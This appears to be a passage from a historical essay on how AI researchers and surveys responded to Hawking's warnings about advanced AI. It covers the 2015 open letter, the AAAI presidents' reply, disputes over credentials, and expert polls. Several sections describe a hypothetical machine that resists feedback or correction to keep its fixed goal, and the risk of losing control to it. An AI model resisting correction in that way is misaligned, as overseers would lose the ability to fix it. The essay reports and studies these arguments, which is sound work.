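In August 2015 GiveWell's staff could not tell whether the signatories had meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) argued that there was reason to worry either way, because experts were either taking the problem seriously or had signed without engaging with it. But a signatory who did not mean to support that research could still have thought about loss of control, judged it remote, and signed because of the short-term research. Selman's comments to the press suggest that he did.

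### The headlines and the money

The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", but nobody had pledged to do that. The Independent's headline began with the names of Hawking and Musk, as its headline on the op-ed had begun with Hawking's.

Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria about superintelligence while raising more immediate concerns, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. An AI takeover was "one angle that you could worry about", he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should study it, much as some physicists calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible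 people trying to build beneficial machines.

Selman's account fits the letter better than it fits FLI. In *AI Risk Why and How*, Krakovna listed the aspects of AI risk for a talk, putting the intelligence explosion first and machines that seek resources and self-preservation second. Popular Science had accused other journalists of lying about the letter, but soon had to add that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Musk had just announced that he would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and had spoken of scenarios in which civilisation does not recover.

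About 300 research groups applied for the money. Krakovna said they requested $100 million in total, ten times what Musk had offered. On 1 July FLI announced $7 million in grants to 37 teams, averaging about $190,000 each.

The applications are good evidence that hundreds of groups were willing to present their work as AI safety. GiveWell had found that mainstream computer scientists paid little attention to the subject before the letter. But researchers need grants, so applying for one is poor evidence that they shared Hawking's fears. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich, who later received an FLI grant, had predicted that offering grants would probably make academics more interested in safety.

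### The AAAI presidents' response

Two weeks after the letter appeared, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), the current and a former president of AAAI, published a statement titled *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They began by observing that "several luminaries" had spoken publicly about AI's threat to humanity. In October they expanded the statement as *Rise of Concerns About AI*. Neither version names Hawking. For the concern that AI might threaten human survival, the October version cites only Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so it is a reply to the luminaries as a group.

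They judged the risk of losing control of machine intelligence to be "very small and far in the future", but wrote that computer scientists must continue to investigate it. They thought five other risks were more pressing:

- Programming errors could have serious consequences, especially in systems that learn or that meet situations nobody foresaw.
- Attackers could change how an AI system behaves by tampering with the data it learns from.
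- Systems could follow instructions too literally, like the enchanted broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 mph.
- People and machines could fail to hand over control safely. Airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding the situation.
- Automation could increase inequality. Dietterich and Horvitz thought it was already partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages.

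Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In the same month, Hawking wrote on Reddit that the danger was competence without the right goals, which is also the problem with the self-driving car. Dietterich and Horvitz differed from him mainly over how powerful such a machine might become. Dietterich had told GiveWell in 2014 that he saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement was likely, partly because learning systems ran out of memory; one assistant program he had worked on filled its disks in about a week.

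Their solution was a machine that reasons about what people intend, asks when it is unsure, and is always open to feedback. GiveWell objected in its August 2015 review that a very intelligent system might understand exactly what people meant and still pursue the flawed goal they had programmed into it. Understanding people's intentions helps only if the machine's goal is to carry them out. Openness to feedback would help too, but by Omohundro's argument a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist any feedback that would change that goal.

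Dietterich and Horvitz ended by calling for deeper study of how superintelligence might lead to "even temporary losses of control", and for safety practices if the risk proved significant. They therefore accepted much of the op-ed's request for research but rejected most of its alarm.

### Stanford and Cambridge in 2016

Horvitz had also started a programme at Stanford University that commissions a report on AI every five years. Horvitz (2014) included loss of control among the topics of *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* and wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

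The study's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016 and was more dismissive. It stated that, unlike in the movies, there was no "race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell objected that serious AI researchers had never before said in public that human-level AI was impossible, and that the report gave no argument or evidence for it. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Russell is right that the report gave no argument, but he read the sentence broadly, since one can doubt that there will be a "race" of robots without thinking human-level AI impossible.

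The following month Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017) calls the new centre a sister organisation. Hawking already sat on CSER's advisory board, so his appearance shows that he was close to the people involved and that they valued his support, but not that the centre exists because of him.

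### What else could explain the shift

Much of this activity began before Hawking's warnings. In 2008 and 2009 Horvitz and Selman chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar in California. Its members expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but thought more research on unexpected behaviour would be valuable. The Stanford study grew out of the panel, and Horvitz proposed it to the university in early 2014. Russell suggested his retreat that February. In April, Dietterich told GiveWell that he would like AAAI to organise meetings on safety. The notes of that conversation do not mention Hawking or the op-ed.

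FLI also began planning the Puerto Rico meeting at least six months ahead, well before the BBC interview. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) describes bringing leading AI researchers together as the new institute's own project. The op-ed named FLI and gave it a famous supporter, which may have helped, but there is no direct evidence that it persuaded anyone to come.

The panel helps explain who organised the meeting, but progress in deep learning is a more likely reason why others were ready to listen. Dietterich, a former member of the panel, recalled that it produced few concrete results. Khatchadourian reports that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted it would take at least twenty years of research before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio was not impressed by it, but he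 went to Puerto Rico and signed the letter. Russell said that nearly all the contemporaries he had talked to could point to progress they had not expected.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave researchers arguments to debate, and Musk provided funding. In his review of the book, Brundage (2015) wrote that it "substantially raises the bar" for work on long-term AI risks, which until then had appeared mainly in conference papers, edited collections and journalists' books. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite it repeatedly in their research agenda, which lists nothing under Hawking's name in its references. Khatchadourian writes that Hawking "echoed" Bostrom's warning, but the op-ed came out months before the book.

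The best evidence for Hawking's influence is that AI researchers felt they had to respond to the publicity. Selman wanted to calm the public, and Dietterich and Horvitz opened their response by mentioning the luminaries' warnings. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex remembered people dismissing AI risk as a worry for "random Internet crackpots". After Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke, the same people said that no real experts believed it, which gave the experts a reason to say what they thought. This evidence does not separate Hawking's influence from that of Musk and Gates. It also suggests that the BBC interview affected the letter's reassuring tone and the headlines more than whether there was a letter at all.

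### Where the signatories stand now

Some people who signed the mild 2015 letter later signed a much stronger one. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023, called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Russell signed it, but LeCun did not. Horvitz and Selman also signed, though in 2015 they had thought the danger remote or not much of a worry.

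Hinton now puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2026), which recalls Hawking's warning in the same paragraph. Hassabis is more hopeful and expects human-level AI to bring "an era of maximum human flourishing", as The Week's *The god in the machine* reports. He says in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He kept building the technology after signing the 2023 statement, and Hawking had never asked researchers to stop.

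Russell is still making the case he made before the op-ed. Koch writes in *Germansplaining* of hearing him at a conference in Munich, in a session called "How Not to Destroy the World with AI". Air Mail reports that he has argued since the 1990s for a change in how people build AI, and that "No one much listened." That claim is too harsh on his fellow researchers, hundreds of whom applied for safety grants within three months of his letter.

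## What lists of names and surveys show about researchers' views

The most common reply to Hawking was that he was not an AI researcher and that actual AI researchers were not worried. Writers supported this by quoting a few well-known researchers, and the blogger Scott Alexander responded with a list of researchers who were worried. Surveys are better evidence than either set of names, but people have drawn opposite conclusions from the surveys too.

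### The dispute over credentials

In January 2015 Bill Gates answered a question about superintelligence on Reddit, and Erik Sofge responded in Popular Science with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Sofge called Gates, Musk and Hawking a "dream team" for people afraid of AI, and said they lacked "any indication that artificial superintelligence is a tangible threat". He quoted four people: the two founders of the start-up Vicarious, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. He said he had picked them for their work on machine learning, not their opinions. He concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence "sneaking up on them".

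In May the writer Ramez Naam made the same case against the same three men in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*. None of them was an AI researcher, he wrote, as far as he knew. (Neither was Naam, who had managed AI researchers.) He quoted four people who were:

- Oren Etzioni argued that intelligence does not bring autonomy with it.
- Michael Littman of Brown University worried about trading programs crashing the economy, but not about computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us".
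- LeCun said that most people who asked whether a superintelligence might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists.
- Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience.

Naam took LeCun's remark from an interview by Sofge, and Littman's had already appeared in March in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015). Because the articles reuse remarks, they provide less independent evidence than they appear to. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* contrasted five people's reassuring views with the warnings of Gates, Hawking and Musk, but one of the five was an economist and another was a professor of ethics. Two of the four people Naam cited, Etzioni and LeCun, had also signed the 2015 open letter.

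The objection to Hawking's credentials has some force, because he had no special knowledge of how fast AI was progressing and his fame added nothing to the case that human-level AI was near. But he had not given a date, and Russell, whose credentials nobody disputed, had co-written the op-ed. The rest of the warning was an argument about what a very capable machine might do, which readers can check regardless of who makes it.

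### Alexander's counter-list

Alexander replied to Naam and Sofge later in May on Slate Star Codex with a list of AI researchers. Each had to be a full professor with highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a large company, and had to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk from superintelligence. He found ten living researchers, including Russell, Sutton, Legg, Shanahan and David McAllester, and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, called machines that design better versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

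These criteria mix up opinions about when superintelligence will arrive with opinions about whether it will be dangerous. The roboticist Hans Moravec is on the list because he expected machines to surpass people by 2050, but he welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

Alexander worried that his list would make the field look divided into believers and sceptics. He wrote that the sceptics repeatedly said that human-level AI was nowhere near and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was being foolish. He agreed with both points, and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Both camps wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem without causing a panic. LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it".

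The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), written from the worried side of the debate, supports Alexander's reading. It predicts that human-level AI will arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but says that making it safe would take several decades of work.

Alexander was largely right about what the two camps wanted done, and Hawking wanted much the same, since he had asked for research rather than a ban. But people can agree on a small research programme and still disagree enormously about the danger. Alexander thought the main remaining dispute was whether AI might improve so abruptly that people would have to solve the problem beforehand.

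Some of Alexander's readers were unimpressed by the names. One compared worried AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, since optimists are more likely to enter such a field. Alexander answered that anyone who dismisses the insiders as biased and the outsiders as ignorant has "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader replied that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but it would make the sceptics' credentials irrelevant too, and the question would have to be judged on the arguments alone.

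Neither list shows how common an opinion was, because a list of names leaves out everyone else. In 2016 a survey team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. One per cent of that group is 16 people, which is more than Alexander listed as sharing Hawking's fears and four times as many as Naam listed as not sharing them. Both lists could therefore have been filled from this group whether 1 per cent or 99 per cent of it shared those fears.

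### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Alexander also cited a survey by two philosophers, Müller and Bostrom, who published a short version in 2014 and the full paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2016. They sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people answered (31 per cent). They defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50 per cent chance that such a machine would exist. They also assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

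| Group | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

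About two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped organise, and those people gave much higher odds of catastrophe than the two more technical groups. The 8 per cent from the most-cited authors is a better guide to mainstream opinion than the overall 18 per cent, but only 29 of them responded.

Sceptics may also have declined to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents to reply, to see whether their views were different, but only three did.

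Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll taken about forty years before Hawking's warnings. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk "negligible", and most of the others thought it "substantial".

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

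Etzioni thought Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that in March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. Eighty replied (41 per cent). The poll's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

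Etzioni published the results that September under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He was arguing against Bostrom, not Hawking. Russell and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not asked respondents whether superintelligent AI was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had counted that as a sign that Russell was not worried. Russell and Dafoe wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

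The percentages correspond to 6, 54 and 20 people, and it is easy to get opposite headlines out of them:

- Add the 54 who said "more than 25 years" to the 20 who said "never", and 92.5 per cent of experts think superintelligence is at least 25 years away. Brown, in *A.I. Experts*, told readers that the survey suggested they had "little to worry about".
- Add the same 54 to the 6 who chose an earlier date, and 75 per cent of experts expect superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell suggested the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

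The second headline slightly overstates the result, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable. Neither headline shows how many Fellows saw a danger. The 54 include Russell, and perhaps also the respondent who told Etzioni "Centuries most likely. But not never." If nobody who answered "never" feared superintelligence, the share of respondents who did could be anywhere from zero to 75 per cent.

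Etzioni apologised for quoting a Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should assess the risk using data. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, quotes him calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, and Hawking had never said it would come sooner.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning authors

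The survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), came closest to testing Hawking's warning. In May and June 2016 they wrote to the 1,634 conference authors, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. To avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views, they offered payment and left the subject out of the invitation. Their definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

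The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be extremely good and a 5 per cent chance that it would be extremely bad, "e.g., human extinction". Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29 per cent thought it was probably right.

The survey also quoted an argument by Russell, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces. Like Hawking on Reddit, Russell combined the danger of mismatched goals with Omohundro's point about survival and resources. He added a mathematical reason to expect bad results from a slightly wrong goal. If a machine optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those variables might be something people care about.

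Seventy per cent of respondents thought Russell's argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 per cent placed it among the most important in the field. Sixty-three per cent said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, emphasised the roughly one-third who did not say this. Most respondents apparently took the problem seriously but did not consider it urgent, much as Dietterich and Horvitz had.

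Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted society to give safety research in general a higher priority, and 12 per cent wanted a lower one. The survey's definition of safety research included work on making AI systems easier to understand, so researchers could support it, as they could the open letter, without sharing Hawking's fears.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. On average, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task within 45 years but every job only after 122 years, even though a machine that can do every task can do every job. Respondents also disagreed with one another; Slate Star Codex noted in 2017 that several were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20 per cent chance or less by 2100.

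Some of their forecasts now look much too slow. The respondents expected it to be about 43 years before machines could routinely think up and prove theorems good enough for top journals. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude, which Williams reported in November 2026, came after ten years, although Alpöge guided the search.

### Whether the surveys show Hawking's effect

None of these three surveys asked about Hawking. The closest question, from 2016, was about how far people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding the research. AI Impacts sorted the 74 written explanations. The most common complaint, in 13 of them, was that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress, while respondents blamed fiction in seven.

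None of the surveys asked the same people before and after Hawking spoke. Müller and Bostrom collected their answers before the op-ed, and Grace and colleagues collected theirs after the AMA, but comparing the two does not show whether opinions changed, because they asked different groups and defined human-level AI differently. Müller and Bostrom also reported the mean chance of catastrophe, while Grace and colleagues reported the median, and a few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. When Grace's team asked about extinction or similar disempowerment in 2023, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

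That paper surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an event on AI risk. Nobody surveyed AI researchers this way before and after the BBC interview, so the surveys cannot show whether Hawking changed researchers' minds, or whether he annoyed them and made them less concerned.

### Surveys since 2016

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at 15 per cent and reports the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome as in 2016. People who had hardly thought about the subject also gave 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment, so alarmed respondents do not explain that median. Individual estimates vary far more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential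 Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99 per cent and LeCun's as effectively zero.

The 2023 results are still a standard reference, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses them as the human benchmark for the answers of 241 AI models. But the results are three years old, and experts have since expressed serious concern about much shorter periods. In late 2025, 272 international experts judged for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if people carried on as usual. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction.

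In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. The figure does not separate those who would slow development from those who would stop it, or show how many expect extinction. Both groups want more than Hawking did in his three warnings, which called for safety research but not for a slowdown.
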